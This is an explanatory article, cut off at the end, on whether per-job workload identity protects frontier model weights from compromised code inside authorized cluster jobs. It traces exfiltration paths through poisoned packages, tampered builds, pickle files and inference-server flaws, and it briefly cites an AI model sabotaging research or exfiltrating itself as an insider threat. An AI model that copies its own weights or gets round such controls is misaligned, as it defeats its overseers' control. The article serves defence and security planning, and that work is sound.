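# Does per-job workload identity protect AI model weights from compromised code?

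## Model weights, cluster jobs and workload identity

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training, billions or trillions of them in a large model. The developer saves them to disk as a checkpoint. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so AI companies restrict access to the file. Much of that restriction applies to programs rather than people. Developers keep a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, on a computing cluster, a pool of machines that runs many programs at once, and only some of those programs need the weights.

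A workload identity is a credential that the cluster issues to a running program so that other systems can identify the program. If each program has its own identity, a company can let a few named programs read the weights of its best model and refuse the rest. But if the code inside a permitted program is malicious, or an attacker has hijacked it, that code can still read the weights because the program has permission.

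### The file and its value

A checkpoint's size is roughly the number of weights times the bytes per weight. Kimi K3, a model that Moonshot AI published for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. That is a little over half a byte per weight, so Moonshot must have rounded most of the weights heavily. At two bytes per weight, a common precision in training, the model would take 5.6 terabytes, which would still fit on one large server drive.

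RAND (2024), an American research organization, argues that the large size of model weights helps defenders, because copying terabytes is easier to notice or prevent than copying a smaller file. A model's architecture (the design into which the weights fit) is far smaller, and an engineer can memorize it.

RAND puts guarding the weights above all else because they cost far more to make than to use once stolen. Making them takes computing power, data and research. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Using a stolen copy takes only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The loss is also permanent. RAND counts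 at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Guarding particular copies no longer serves a purpose once a developer publishes the weights itself, as Moonshot did.

### Which jobs read the weights

A job is a program that a cluster runs, such as a training run, an inference server or an evaluation. A weight-reading job is one whose permissions allow it to obtain usable model weights.

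Training jobs write checkpoints and read the latest one back after a crash. An inference server, which answers users' requests, loads the whole model into its processors' memory. Fine-tuning starts from a finished checkpoint and trains it further on new data. Interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, usually needs the model loaded in a process that the researcher controls, because researchers study internal values that the model's normal answers don't include.

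Only some evaluation jobs need to read the weights. A test that sends prompts and scores the replies can use the inference server without reading the weight file, but a test that modifies the model or runs before any server exists has to load it. The number of jobs that read the weights is therefore partly a design choice. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights.

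### Identity, authentication and authorization

The argument about per-job identity depends on distinguishing identity, authentication and authorization, which people often confuse. Identity is a name for a process, such as "the inference server for the frontier model." Authentication proves that the process has that identity. Authorization determines what the process may do, such as read one checkpoint and no other. A system can identify and authenticate every job correctly and still give the weights to the wrong one because someone wrote a careless authorization rule.

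### How a job gets its credential and its checkpoint

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identity. SPIRE is a widely used implementation of it, with a central server and an agent on every machine. The sequence below follows SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* up to the point where the workload receives its credential. The remaining steps follow Square's *AWS OIDC Authentication with SPIFFE*, which describes the route the payments company built from its own data centres to cloud storage.

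1. An administrator registers the job in advance. The entry pairs a name, the SPIFFE ID, with properties that a process must have to receive that name, such as the user account it runs under, its file path or its service account in the cluster's scheduler.
2. When the agent starts on a machine, it proves to the server which machine that is, for example with an identity document from the cloud provider or a key in a security chip. The server then sends the agent only the entries that apply to that machine.
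3. The scheduler starts the job, and the job requests its identity from the agent over a local connection. It presents no password and need not know its own name.
4. The agent gets the caller's process number from the operating system, looks up the properties of that process, and compares them with the entries. If they match, it returns a signed credential.
5. The job's helper program sends a signed token to the cloud provider. The provider checks the signature against the SPIRE server's public keys, checks that the name is one that the requested role accepts, and returns temporary storage credentials.
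6. The job presents those to the storage service, which applies the role's permissions and sends the checkpoint.

Every credential in this chain is short-lived. A certificate lasts one hour by default and a token five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. Temporary credentials from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also last one hour by default. A customer can shorten that to 15 minutes or, if the role allows it, extend it to as much as 12 hours. Expiry stops new requests to storage but doesn't affect a copy of the weights the job has already loaded.

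SPIFFE's documentation calls the checks in steps 2 and 4 "attestation". Elsewhere in this field, the word usually refers to a stricter check, in which hardware provides signed evidence of which code and configuration a machine is running. A company has to add that check separately.

### One credential for the cluster, or one for each job

The older arrangement is a shared secret. Before the change at Square, an application's owner created a cloud user, copied its access keys into a file and uploaded the file to a secrets store. Some keys had not changed for years. Avirneni (2025), in *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD*, describes the same practice in the automated systems that build and deploy software, where several teams' jobs reuse one account with broad permissions and it is hard to tell afterwards which job did what. Teleport's *What SPIFFE Answers for Workload Identity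 and What It Doesn’t* gives an extreme first-hand example, in which thousands of machines ran services under domain administrator credentials because that was easier than working out which permissions each service needed.

When jobs on an AI cluster share a credential, the storage service cannot distinguish between them, so it cannot allow the inference server to access model weights while denying access to a script that cleans up log files. Per-job identity makes this possible. It is workload identity fine-grained enough that each job, or each narrow kind of job, has its own permissions.

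Installing SPIFFE does not by itself give each job its own identity. A "workload" in the standard can be a single process or a service spread over many machines, and the administrator's entries determine how finely workloads are distinguished. If fifty jobs run under one service account and the entry checks only that account, all fifty receive the same identity. SPIFFE also assumes that a malicious workload cannot steal another's credentials after the agent issues them, but the standard does not specify how strong that isolation must be or how to achieve it. If two jobs share a machine and one can read the other's memory, it can steal the other's credentials, so their separate identities protect very little.

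### What the identity system checks, and what it leaves to policy

The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, describes verifying both the machine and how the workload arrived on it. A successful check therefore supports only the conclusion that a process with the registered properties is running on a recognized machine. Even this conclusion depends on the machine's operating system, because the agent gets its facts about the process from there.

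Avirneni states that SPIFFE provides identity and that a separate policy system maps identities to access. Teleport, which sells a policy layer of this kind and so has an interest in the point, calls authorization the half of the problem that determines whether a system is secure. It adds that the standard also specifies little about who may register an identity and on what conditions. The complaint is fair, because an engineer who can edit the registration entries can give the inference server's name to their own program, which will then pass every later check.

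Some deployments partly check a job's code. An entry can require a particular hash, or digital fingerprint, of the job's container image, the package that holds its software. This blocks a swapped image but does not check how the code behaves. If the registered image already contains a poisoned library, the hash will match on every run. The check also does not help if an attacker exploits a bug after the job has started, because the process keeps the same user account, path and image.

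### Compromised code and stolen credentials

Authorized-but-compromised code is code that runs with valid permissions but acts for an attacker, because someone tampered with it, exploited it or wrote it maliciously. Several of the ways to steal weights that RAND lists involve such code, including exploiting flaws in machine-learning software, sabotaging that software's supply chain, and using prompts that cause a system to execute code.

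The identity field has put much more work into a different problem, in which an attacker copies a token out of a job and uses it from another machine. A short lifetime limits how long the stolen token works. Square also writes the intended cloud account into each token, so that every other account rejects it. The thief can still take on any other role that the application holds in that account. Square accepted this because a finer limit would have run into AWS's cap of 100 permitted audiences per identity provider. SPIFFE advises using certificates instead of tokens where possible, because anyone who intercepts a token can replay it, while a certificate is useless without its private key. Teleport wants tokens to be tied to a private key too.

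None of these measures stops compromised code running inside an authorized job, because that code doesn't need to take the credential anywhere. It runs in the right process on the right machine, and when its one-hour credential expires, it requests and receives a new one. The storage log records the expected job reading the expected file. An attacker who controls this code can also copy the credential and use it elsewhere, so the two problems can occur together, but a defence against credential theft is not evidence of a defence against compromised code in an authorized job.

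### RAND's five levels of attacker

How much this matters depends on who is attacking. RAND sorts security for model weights into five levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop, and proposes controls for each. A later RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), renames the levels WSL1 to WSL5 and reprints the estimates of what each kind of attacker can spend on one operation.

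| Level | Attacker it should stop | Upper scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access |
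| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion, plus access built over decades |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. SL3 is especially relevant here because its attackers include insiders. An employee who can change the source code of a job that reads the weights does not need to break into anything to produce code that is authorized but compromised.

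### An invented laboratory

A single example makes the quantities easier to follow. The laboratory and its figures are invented.

The lab runs 200 jobs on one cluster and owns one frontier model, whose checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes, close to the size of Kimi K3. A checkpoint that size could hold one trillion weights at two bytes each or four trillion at half a byte each. Five jobs read the weights: a training run, an inference server, a fine-tuning run, an interpretability job, and an evaluation that has to load the model directly. The other 195 jobs clean data, train small models, test software, generate dashboards, or run evaluations that send prompts to the inference server.

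The laboratory used to give all 200 jobs the same storage credential. It now issues each job its own through a system like SPIRE, and the storage policy lets only the five named jobs read the frontier checkpoint. Each credential lasts one hour. A job that reads slower than about 0.56 gigabytes a second can't load 2 terabytes in that time, so it renews its credential partway through. Renewal is automatic, and a 30-day training run goes through at least 720 credentials without anyone looking at them.

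## Tracing how an authorized job can copy the weights

Per-job identity stops most of the invented laboratory's jobs from reading the frontier checkpoint, but it must allow the five jobs that need the weights to read them. Three premises underlie the argument that it cannot protect the weights from compromised code in one of those five jobs.

1. A weight-reading job must hold usable weights. An inference server can't compute an answer from numbers it cannot read.
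2. The code inside the job decides what happens to the data the job holds.
3. Access control finishes its work before the misuse begins. It settles whether this job may read this file, and for these five jobs the correct answer is yes.

Workload identity only lets the access-control system identify which job is making a request, so it cannot by itself prevent compromised code in an authorized job from copying the weights.

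This conclusion covers only making the copy. A control on outbound data may still keep the copy from leaving the cluster.

### The confinement problem

This problem long predates AI clusters. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on private data. A cautious customer gives the service access only to the items it needs. Lampson points out that even when the customer has prevented all unauthorized access, the service can still work badly or leak the data to the service's owner. Bad work leaves evidence in its wrong outputs, but a leak generally leaves none.

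Here the laboratory is the customer, the inference software is the service, and the weights are the private data. An attacker who has tampered with the software takes the place of the service's owner. The storage policy that admits five jobs corresponds to the cautious customer's short list of grants. A compromised inference server can leak the weights while still answering users correctly, so nobody will notice the leak from the quality of its answers.

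Lampson called the task of stopping such leaks the confinement problem and described three types of escape route. A program can write data where another program will later read it, or hide data in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. It can also signal through effects not intended for communication, such as how heavily it loads the machine. An inference server has all three routes, since it writes logs, answers users and shares hardware.

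Lampson's simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He judged that impractical, and an inference server that can't communicate is useless. His more workable rule is that the customer must be able to determine everything the program puts into its outputs. This is feasible for a bill, because the customer can calculate the right amount in advance. It is much harder for a language model, because nobody knows the answer until the model has run.

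The size of the weights helps the defender. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could carry a few bits or tens of bits. Two terabytes of weights is 16 trillion bits, so at ten bits per bill an attacker would need 1.6 trillion bills. Subtle channels can leak a password or an encryption key, but stealing a whole frontier model requires much more bandwidth.

### The confused deputy

Code can misuse its permissions without being malicious. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a commercial computing service that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The service's billing file was in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for some debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

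The compiler had two sources of authority, its user's permissions and its own permission to write in the directory, and it had no way to specify which one it was using. An inference server is in a similar position because it handles requests from people who aren't allowed to read the weights, using its own permission to read them. A mistake in how it handles a request can therefore let an attacker use that permission without replacing any code.

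Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that names a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write debugging output only with a capability that the user had supplied, so the user could not direct that output to the billing file. This protects an honest program from being tricked, but it does much less against hostile code in a weight-reading job, because the job has to hold a capability for the checkpoint and the code can use it. Hardy treats that case, the Trojan horse, as a companion problem.

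In the later paper *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define freedom from such attacks and relate it to information-flow integrity, which concerns what untrusted input may influence. Copying weights is a failure of confidentiality, which concerns where secret data may go. A laboratory could therefore fix every confused deputy on its cluster and still have its weights copied.

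### Who may read, and where the data may go

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US standards agency's catalogue of security measures, lists access enforcement (AC-3) and information flow enforcement (AC-4) as separate controls. AC-3 applies the rules on who may access what. AC-4 governs "where information can travel within a system and between systems", which NIST contrasts with who is allowed to access the information. Per-job identity makes AC-3 much more precise, but a laboratory can implement AC-3 perfectly without implementing AC-4 at all.

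One kind of access control, however, does restrict what a program can do with data after reading it. The current control text in FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* distinguishes discretionary from mandatory access control. A discretionary policy may leave a program free to pass information it can access to others, while under a mandatory policy the system prevents the program from passing it to anyone unauthorized. A mandatory policy that covered the weights would contradict the premise that access control finishes before misuse begins.

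The premise holds in the invented laboratory, where a storage policy controls whether the file is sent but has no effect once it arrives. It probably holds for many real systems too. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, includes basic access enforcement in all three of its baselines, information flow enforcement in two, and the mandatory access control enhancement in none.

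Identity can also help with flow control. An enhancement of AC-4 calls for identifying and authenticating the source and destination of a transfer, down to the individual application or service. With per-job identity, a laboratory can write one outbound rule for the inference server and another for the training run, which it could not do when all 200 jobs shared a credential. The outbound rule stops the copy from leaving, and the job's identity determines which rule applies.

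### One inference server, step by step

Suppose an attacker has inserted a compromised library into the laboratory's inference server, and the laboratory has approved and registered the resulting container image without detecting the compromise. Everything else works as designed.

| Step | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The scheduler fetches the server's image | Image hash against the registered hash | Passes, because the registered image contains the library |
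| The machine's agent contacts the SPIRE server | Identity document or security-chip key | Passes, because the machine is genuine |
| The server process requests its identity | User account, file path and service account | Passes, because this is the registered process |
| The helper program exchanges a token for storage credentials | Signature, name and permitted role | Passes |
| The server requests the 2-terabyte checkpoint | Storage policy for the frontier model | Passes, because the server is one of the five named jobs |
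| The server loads the weights into memory | None | The server cannot work without them |
| The library reads the weights from the server's memory | None | The library runs inside the same process |
| The library tries to send them to an outside address | An outbound network rule, if the laboratory has one | Depends entirely on that rule |

Every check works as designed, but the table shows where a different design could interrupt the attack. Someone could catch the library before registering the image, and a rule on outbound traffic could block the last step. Stricter identity checks in between would not help, because the compromised server meets any condition that the genuine server meets.

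### Why a short credential does not help

At an illustrative 10 gigabytes per second, the server reads the checkpoint in

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per second = 200 seconds,

or three minutes and 20 seconds. The laboratory's one-hour credential lasts long enough to read the model 18 times, and even a 15-minute one would leave time for four and a half reads.

A credential lifetime below 200 seconds would not prevent the theft. The server needs 200 seconds to load the model, so it would have to renew its credential partway through. The poisoned library makes no storage request of its own, and instead copies the weights from memory once the server has loaded them. Any lifetime that blocked the library from getting the weights would therefore also stop the server from loading the model.

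The 200 seconds covers only the transfer from storage into the job. The time needed to send 2 terabytes out of the cluster depends on the outbound connection, and credential lifetimes don't affect that either.

### A shorter route through the usual phases of an attack

When Anthropic raised its security for the release of Claude Opus 4, it published the routes to weight theft that it had considered. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists six attack vectors and assigns them to phases:

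- **Initial compromise:** employee devices, the supply chain, physical attacks, and cloud-hosted infrastructure and services.
- **Lateral movement or permission elevation:** privilege escalation, in which an attacker with limited access extends it to sensitive data such as weights.
- **Target acquisition and exfiltration:** theft of the data through the network, compromised devices or third-party services.

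Per-job identity helps mostly in the middle phase, when an attacker who already has a foothold must gain permission to read the checkpoint. An attacker whose poisoned package lands in the laboratory's dashboard job has to get through this phase, because that job can't read the checkpoint. If the same package lands in the inference server, the attacker can skip the phase, because the code has permission from the moment it starts.

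In 2024, RAND found 38 attack vectors in nine categories and judged that attackers had used the vast majority of them in the real world. Most of the experts it consulted agreed, however, that the feasibility of the AI-specific vectors was very uncertain. These include flaws in machine-learning software and deliberate compromise of its supply chain. Attackers have since compromised machine-learning packages repeatedly, which removes much of the doubt about supply-chain attacks. None of the incidents below is a known theft of frontier weights, but they show how attackers get code into such jobs and what permissions they obtain.

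### Poisoned packages

Machine-learning jobs depend on large amounts of outside code, much of it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. On May 11, 2026, security researchers discovered an attack that had placed malicious versions of two packages on PyPI and more than 170 on npm, the equivalent index for JavaScript. One of the two PyPI packages was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the library for calling Mistral's models.

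The malware in mistralai version 2.4.6 ran when a program imported the library, according to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes prompts to many companies' models. It never ran in LiteLLM itself, which calls Mistral's service directly and never imports the library. Code that runs on import runs inside the program that imports it, so any job that loaded version 2.4.6 gave the attacker that job's permissions.

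In March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's own package, which LiteLLM says were live for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM traced the problem to Trivy, a security scanner that the attackers had compromised first, so even a tool that a company installs to find malicious code can let attackers in. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* connects the incident to a hijacked maintainer account and describes the same group's attack on another security company's tools the day before.

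The attacks continued in November. According to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026), attackers took over a package that Microsoft publishes for building AI agents and released two versions, about half an hour apart, that stole login details. Such releases are short-lived, which limits the damage, but only for jobs that don't fetch new versions automatically. A laboratory that waits a few days before adopting a release would have avoided the March versions of LiteLLM.

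### A tampered build

LiteLLM was compromised a second time in October 2026, in a way that bears more directly on the value of identity checks. The project's own release system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, and every identity involved in the release was valid.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that someone at the project published by mistake in May. The file contained the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents. Staff noticed the error quickly and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On October 10 an attacker used the key to enter that system and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of the project's account. That token gave owner-level access to all the project's code repositories. From there the attacker obtained similar tokens belonging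 to two engineers.

A release normally needed one engineer to start it and a special account, tied to a physical device in the office, to approve it. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker redirected the release system to a malicious repository, started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. The system could check only that two accounts were used, so it could not detect that one person was using both. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the stricter rule anyway.

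The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. PyPI's copy was frozen by 13:23, and the last container images were gone by 14:20. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026), an analysis for the security company SafeDep, reports that the malware started with any Python process on the host, including programs that never used LiteLLM. One part collected passwords, cloud credentials and keys to AI services. Another checked in every hour and could download and run further code. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) also describes the credential theft and remote code loading.

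The malware ran inside the affected programs, so the attacker gained their permissions. KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026) reports that on cloud machines the malware also requested the credentials of the machine's own cloud role. If the invented laboratory gives each job a narrow identity but leaves its machines with a broad role that can read the checkpoint, malware in the dashboard job can use the machine's role instead of the job's identity.

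The incident also shows the limits of code signing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, would allow only tested and signed code on systems with direct access to the weights. That rule blocks code that never went through the approved process. But a signature proves which release system produced a package, and in October the attacker was directing the release system. Comparing the package with its public source would have revealed more. Singh found that no public commit contained the malicious folder, and that the release did not match the source version named on its label.

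### Unsafe model files

A model file can carry code. Python's pickle format, for example, saves objects as instructions for rebuilding them, and those instructions can run other programs when the file is loaded. Loading a pickle file from an untrusted source can therefore run an attacker's code.

In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, whose files opened a connection to an outside machine when loaded. The code would have run with all the permissions of the job that loaded the file. The site's scanner had not flagged either model. ReversingLabs thought they were probably a trial of the technique rather than part of a live campaign, so they are evidence that this route exists, but not that anyone has used it to steal weights.

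In the invented laboratory, the weights are at risk when a job reads both the frontier checkpoint and a file from outside. For example, the fine-tuning run might load a small public model to score its outputs. The storage policy would allow both reads, and the code in the public file would then run in the same process as the frontier weights. Formats such as safetensors remove this particular risk because they store weights without executable code.

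### Flaws in inference and scheduling software

An attacker who exploits a bug in an inference server can take over a program that is already running with the right identity. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, that could let an outsider take control of it without logging in. The attacker would then have had the server's own permissions, including access to any model it had loaded. NVIDIA released a fix, and the flaws were not known to have been used in an attack.

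A flaw in software that handles prompts doesn't necessarily expose the weights. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* describes a 2026 flaw in how LiteLLM checks callers' keys, which allowed tampering with its database queries. LiteLLM is a gateway that holds keys to other companies' services and forwards prompts to them. It doesn't hold the models, so taking it over would yield no weights. Consistent with this, Jensen and Wang report that the October attacker, once inside LiteLLM's systems, looked mainly for tokens that give access to AI providers' services.

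An intruder can also use job-scheduling software to start a new job instead of hijacking an existing one. Ray, a widely used system for spreading machine-learning work across a cluster, accepted jobs without a login by default. Its developer, Anyscale, expected users to keep it on a closed network, but many did not. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been running their own jobs on exposed Ray clusters for about seven months, and in November 2025 it reported a second campaign. Much of the activity was cryptocurrency mining.

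If all of Ray's programs share one identity, such an intruder's job gets it too, along with a weight-reading job's permissions. If the laboratory registers a narrower identity for each job, the intruder gets an identity without permission to read the checkpoint. This is the only compromise discussed here in which per-job identity could stop the attacker from reading the weights, provided the intruder can't also read a neighbouring job's memory.

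### A malicious insider's change

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said its commercial models were unaffected. The intern worked on the project, so already had legitimate access to its training work. This was sabotage, but a code change that copied the weights would also run with the training job's permissions.

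RAND's experts disagreed about many threats, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Anthropic placed "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its 2025 protections, defining them as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer who maintains the inference server seems to fit that definition. Anthropic was open about the exclusion and committed to stronger protections at higher levels, but its 2025 measures can't be assumed to stop this kind of attack.

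Anthropic requires any employee who needs access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires automatically. These requirements apply to people, and a job that already has permission to load the model does not go through them each time it starts. An insider who changes the job's code therefore never has to request access to the weights personally.

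Code review is the control that applies to the insider's change. Anthropic says it requires additional reviews for some changes to its most sensitive repositories, along with signed commits and named owners for critical parts of the code. How much review helps depends on whether the reviewer would recognize a harmful change that a skilled insider has tried to make look routine. Thiergart and colleagues also count an AI model that tries to sabotage research or exfiltrate itself as a distinct form of insider threat. If such a model writes code for a job that reads the weights, its changes need the same scrutiny as an engineer's.

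### Where the argument does not apply

The argument applies only to jobs that hold usable weights, and many jobs that use a model don't. In the invented laboratory, the evaluations that send prompts to the inference server receive only text. Malicious code in one of them can steal the prompts and answers, but it can't copy the checkpoint because the job never receives it. The argument no longer applies to a job that switches from loading the weights directly to querying a server that returns only text.

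An attacker who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model to imitate it. RAND includes this technique, called distillation, among its attack vectors, although it reproduces the model's behaviour without copying its weights. A job that queries the model can also send a request that exploits a flaw in the inference server, as an outsider could have done with Triton. If that succeeds, the attacker's code runs in the server and can copy the weights the server is authorized to read.

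A large model is often split into parts, called shards, that run on separate machines. If the laboratory's 2-terabyte model were split evenly across eight machines, compromised code on one of them would have access to 250 gigabytes, which is not a working model. Sharding limits the exposure only if the attacker can't reach the other seven machines, but if all eight run the same image, they would all load the same poisoned library.

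The premise that a job's code decides what happens to its data also has limits. A laboratory can split a job so that the parts most exposed to attack, such as the code that parses users' requests, run in a separate process that cannot read the weights. Compromised code in that process has much the same access to the weights as a querying job. This works only if the separation is enforced, and the process that runs the model still needs the weights.

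Hardware might one day restrict even that process to a fixed set of approved operations. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker can still move data out by combining several individually approved operations, and current AI processors have no mechanism to prevent this. They suggest allowing only larger blocks of computation verified not to leak data, alone or in combination, though they expect this to make the software more complex to build.

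## Estimating how much per-job identity limits the damage

Per-job identity reduces the number of jobs in which compromised code could copy the weights. A laboratory can estimate how much this helps by working out each job's blast radius, the set of models and systems an attacker can reach after compromising that job.

### Mapping who can read what

1. List every job, including temporary and debugging jobs.
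2. List every model and every stored copy of it.
3. Draw a line from each job to each copy it can read.
4. Count the lines from both ends. The lines leaving a job lead to the models an attacker gets by compromising it. The lines arriving at a model come from the jobs whose compromise would expose it.

*Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), a paper on AI agents that investigate cloud security, includes both counts among its test questions: which secrets a compromised workload exposes, and how many identities can read each secret. The third step is the hardest because a policy attached to the job's role may grant access, another attached to the storage may also grant it, and conditions may narrow either grant. The paper notes that no system stores the combined result, so someone has to compute it.

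The map also needs lines for indirect access. If the dashboard job can take on the inference server's role, change the server's image, or read the server's memory on a shared machine, the job can in effect read the frontier model.

Suppose the invented laboratory also stores last year's model, which no job uses any more, and a small speech model that two jobs use. Under the shared credential, all 200 jobs can read all three models, which makes 600 lines between jobs and models. Per-job identity leaves seven, with five to the frontier model and two to the speech model. This 99% reduction overstates the benefit because most of the remaining lines lead to the most valuable model.

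Ready-made scores can mislead in a similar way. *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (2025) proposes a "Blast Radius Distance" to measure how widely an identity's data permissions spread across Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The score treats a whole subscription, which can hold many resources, as a single point, so it can't distinguish a job that reads one checkpoint from a job that reads every checkpoint in the same subscription.

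### The yearly chance of exposure

Assume, purely for illustration, that attackers have a 1% chance of compromising any given job in a year, independently of the others. Each job then gets through the year safely with probability 0.99, and all 200 do so with probability 0.99^200, or about 0.13. While the jobs share a credential, any one compromise exposes the frontier model, so the yearly chance of exposure is

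1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

When only five jobs can read the model, it is

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5%.

"Exposure" here means that an attacker's code is running in a job that can read the weights. The code still has to copy them out of the cluster.

In this calculation, attackers have an 87% chance of getting into at least one of the 200 jobs with or without per-job identity. With it, the jobs they get into usually can't read the frontier model.

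### Flaws that many jobs share

The assumption of independence overstates how much per-job identity limits the damage. Jobs on one cluster use the same scheduler and drivers, and often the same base image, the layer of system software on which each job's container is built. A flaw in any of these can expose many jobs at once.

Suppose there is a 2% yearly chance that attackers exploit a flaw common to all 200 jobs. The model stays safe only if that doesn't happen and none of the five readers falls separately, so the chance of exposure becomes

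1 − (0.98 × 0.99^5) ≈ 7%.

Narrowing permissions changes only the exponent, which is the number of jobs that can read the model. With one such job, the result is about 3%. Finer permissions can't lower it below 2% while any job reads the model, even if that job has no weaknesses of its own, because the common flaw affects whichever job holds the permission.

The 1% and 2% are invented, so it is worth seeing which conclusions survive a change in them.

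| Independent yearly chance per job | 200 readers, no common flaw | Five readers, no common flaw | Five readers, 2% common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 87% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 23% | 24% |

Cutting the readers from 200 to five lowers the risk in every row. The common flaw matters most where individual jobs are well protected. At 0.1% per job, it accounts for most of the remaining risk, so a laboratory would gain more from securing its base image than from removing another reader. At 5% per job, most of the remaining risk comes from the individual jobs.

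Nuclear reliability engineers have long modelled failures of this kind. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, groups components likely to fail from the same cause, usually because they are similar in manufacturer, maintenance or environment. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* describes the simplest model, which assumes that the common cause makes every component in the group fail at once. The 2% flaw is also a common cause of this kind.

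The engineers' usual remedy, using different designs for components that back each other up, doesn't work here, because an attacker needs to compromise only one reader, while a plant loses a safety function only when all the backups fail. If the laboratory gave its five readers five different base images, each with its own 2% chance of a flaw, the chance of exposure would rise to about 14%. A smaller base image and faster patching would help more, as would a second layer of defence that doesn't depend on the image. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely.

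Software from different suppliers can also share a flaw. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes nearly identical unsafe code in inference servers from Meta, NVIDIA, Modular and the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. All of them used pickle, an unsafe Python data format, to unpack network messages without requiring a login, so an attacker who could reach the connection could run code in the server. Developers had copied files between projects, and the vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. A laboratory that ran two of these servers and treated their risks as independent would have underestimated the risk of both being compromised together.

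The right figure for the common flaw also depends on the attacker. A 2% floor might be reasonable against criminals but far too low against a leading state. RAND expects capable attackers to hold several unreported vulnerabilities at a time, and states have a strong incentive to find flaws in widely used software because they can use each one in many operations. RAND counts 21 high-severity flaws in nine years in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

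### Which models benefit most

The three models in the hypothetical laboratory start with the same exposure but end with very different levels of it. The chances below include the 2% for the common flaw.

| Model | Readers with a shared credential | Readers with per-job identity | Yearly chance of exposure, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 200 | 5 | 87% to 7% |
| Small speech model | 200 | 2 | 87% to 4% |
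| Last year's model | 200 | 0 | 87% to 0% through jobs |

Last year's model benefits most. The floor does not apply to it because none of the 200 jobs may read it, so even a flaw in all of them would not expose the file. An attacker would have to go through the storage system or an administrator instead. The same applies to the old checkpoints that a long training run leaves behind. Those from the last days of training may be nearly as valuable as the finished model, so removing read access to them is worthwhile and takes the laboratory very little effort.

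The frontier model gains least, and the table probably flatters it. The inference server is one job with one identity, but a popular model needs many copies of the server running at once. Suppose the laboratory runs 100. If the 1% chance applied to each copy separately, then the 100 copies and the other four readers would give

1 − 0.99^104 ≈ 65%,

even without the common flaw. The copies run the same software, so a poisoned library would hit them all together, and counting it 100 times would be wrong. But an attacker who takes over one machine through its own hardware or a mistake in its setup compromises only the copy on that machine, and each extra machine adds another chance of that. The true figure lies somewhere between 5% and 65%, depending on how much of the risk comes from individual machines.

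Giving each copy its own name would help investigators find the compromised one but would not reduce the exposure, because every copy still has to load the same model.

### Giving each process only its shard

When the inference server's model is split across eight machines, the laboratory can give each process an identity that can read only its own shard, which is an eighth of the weights.

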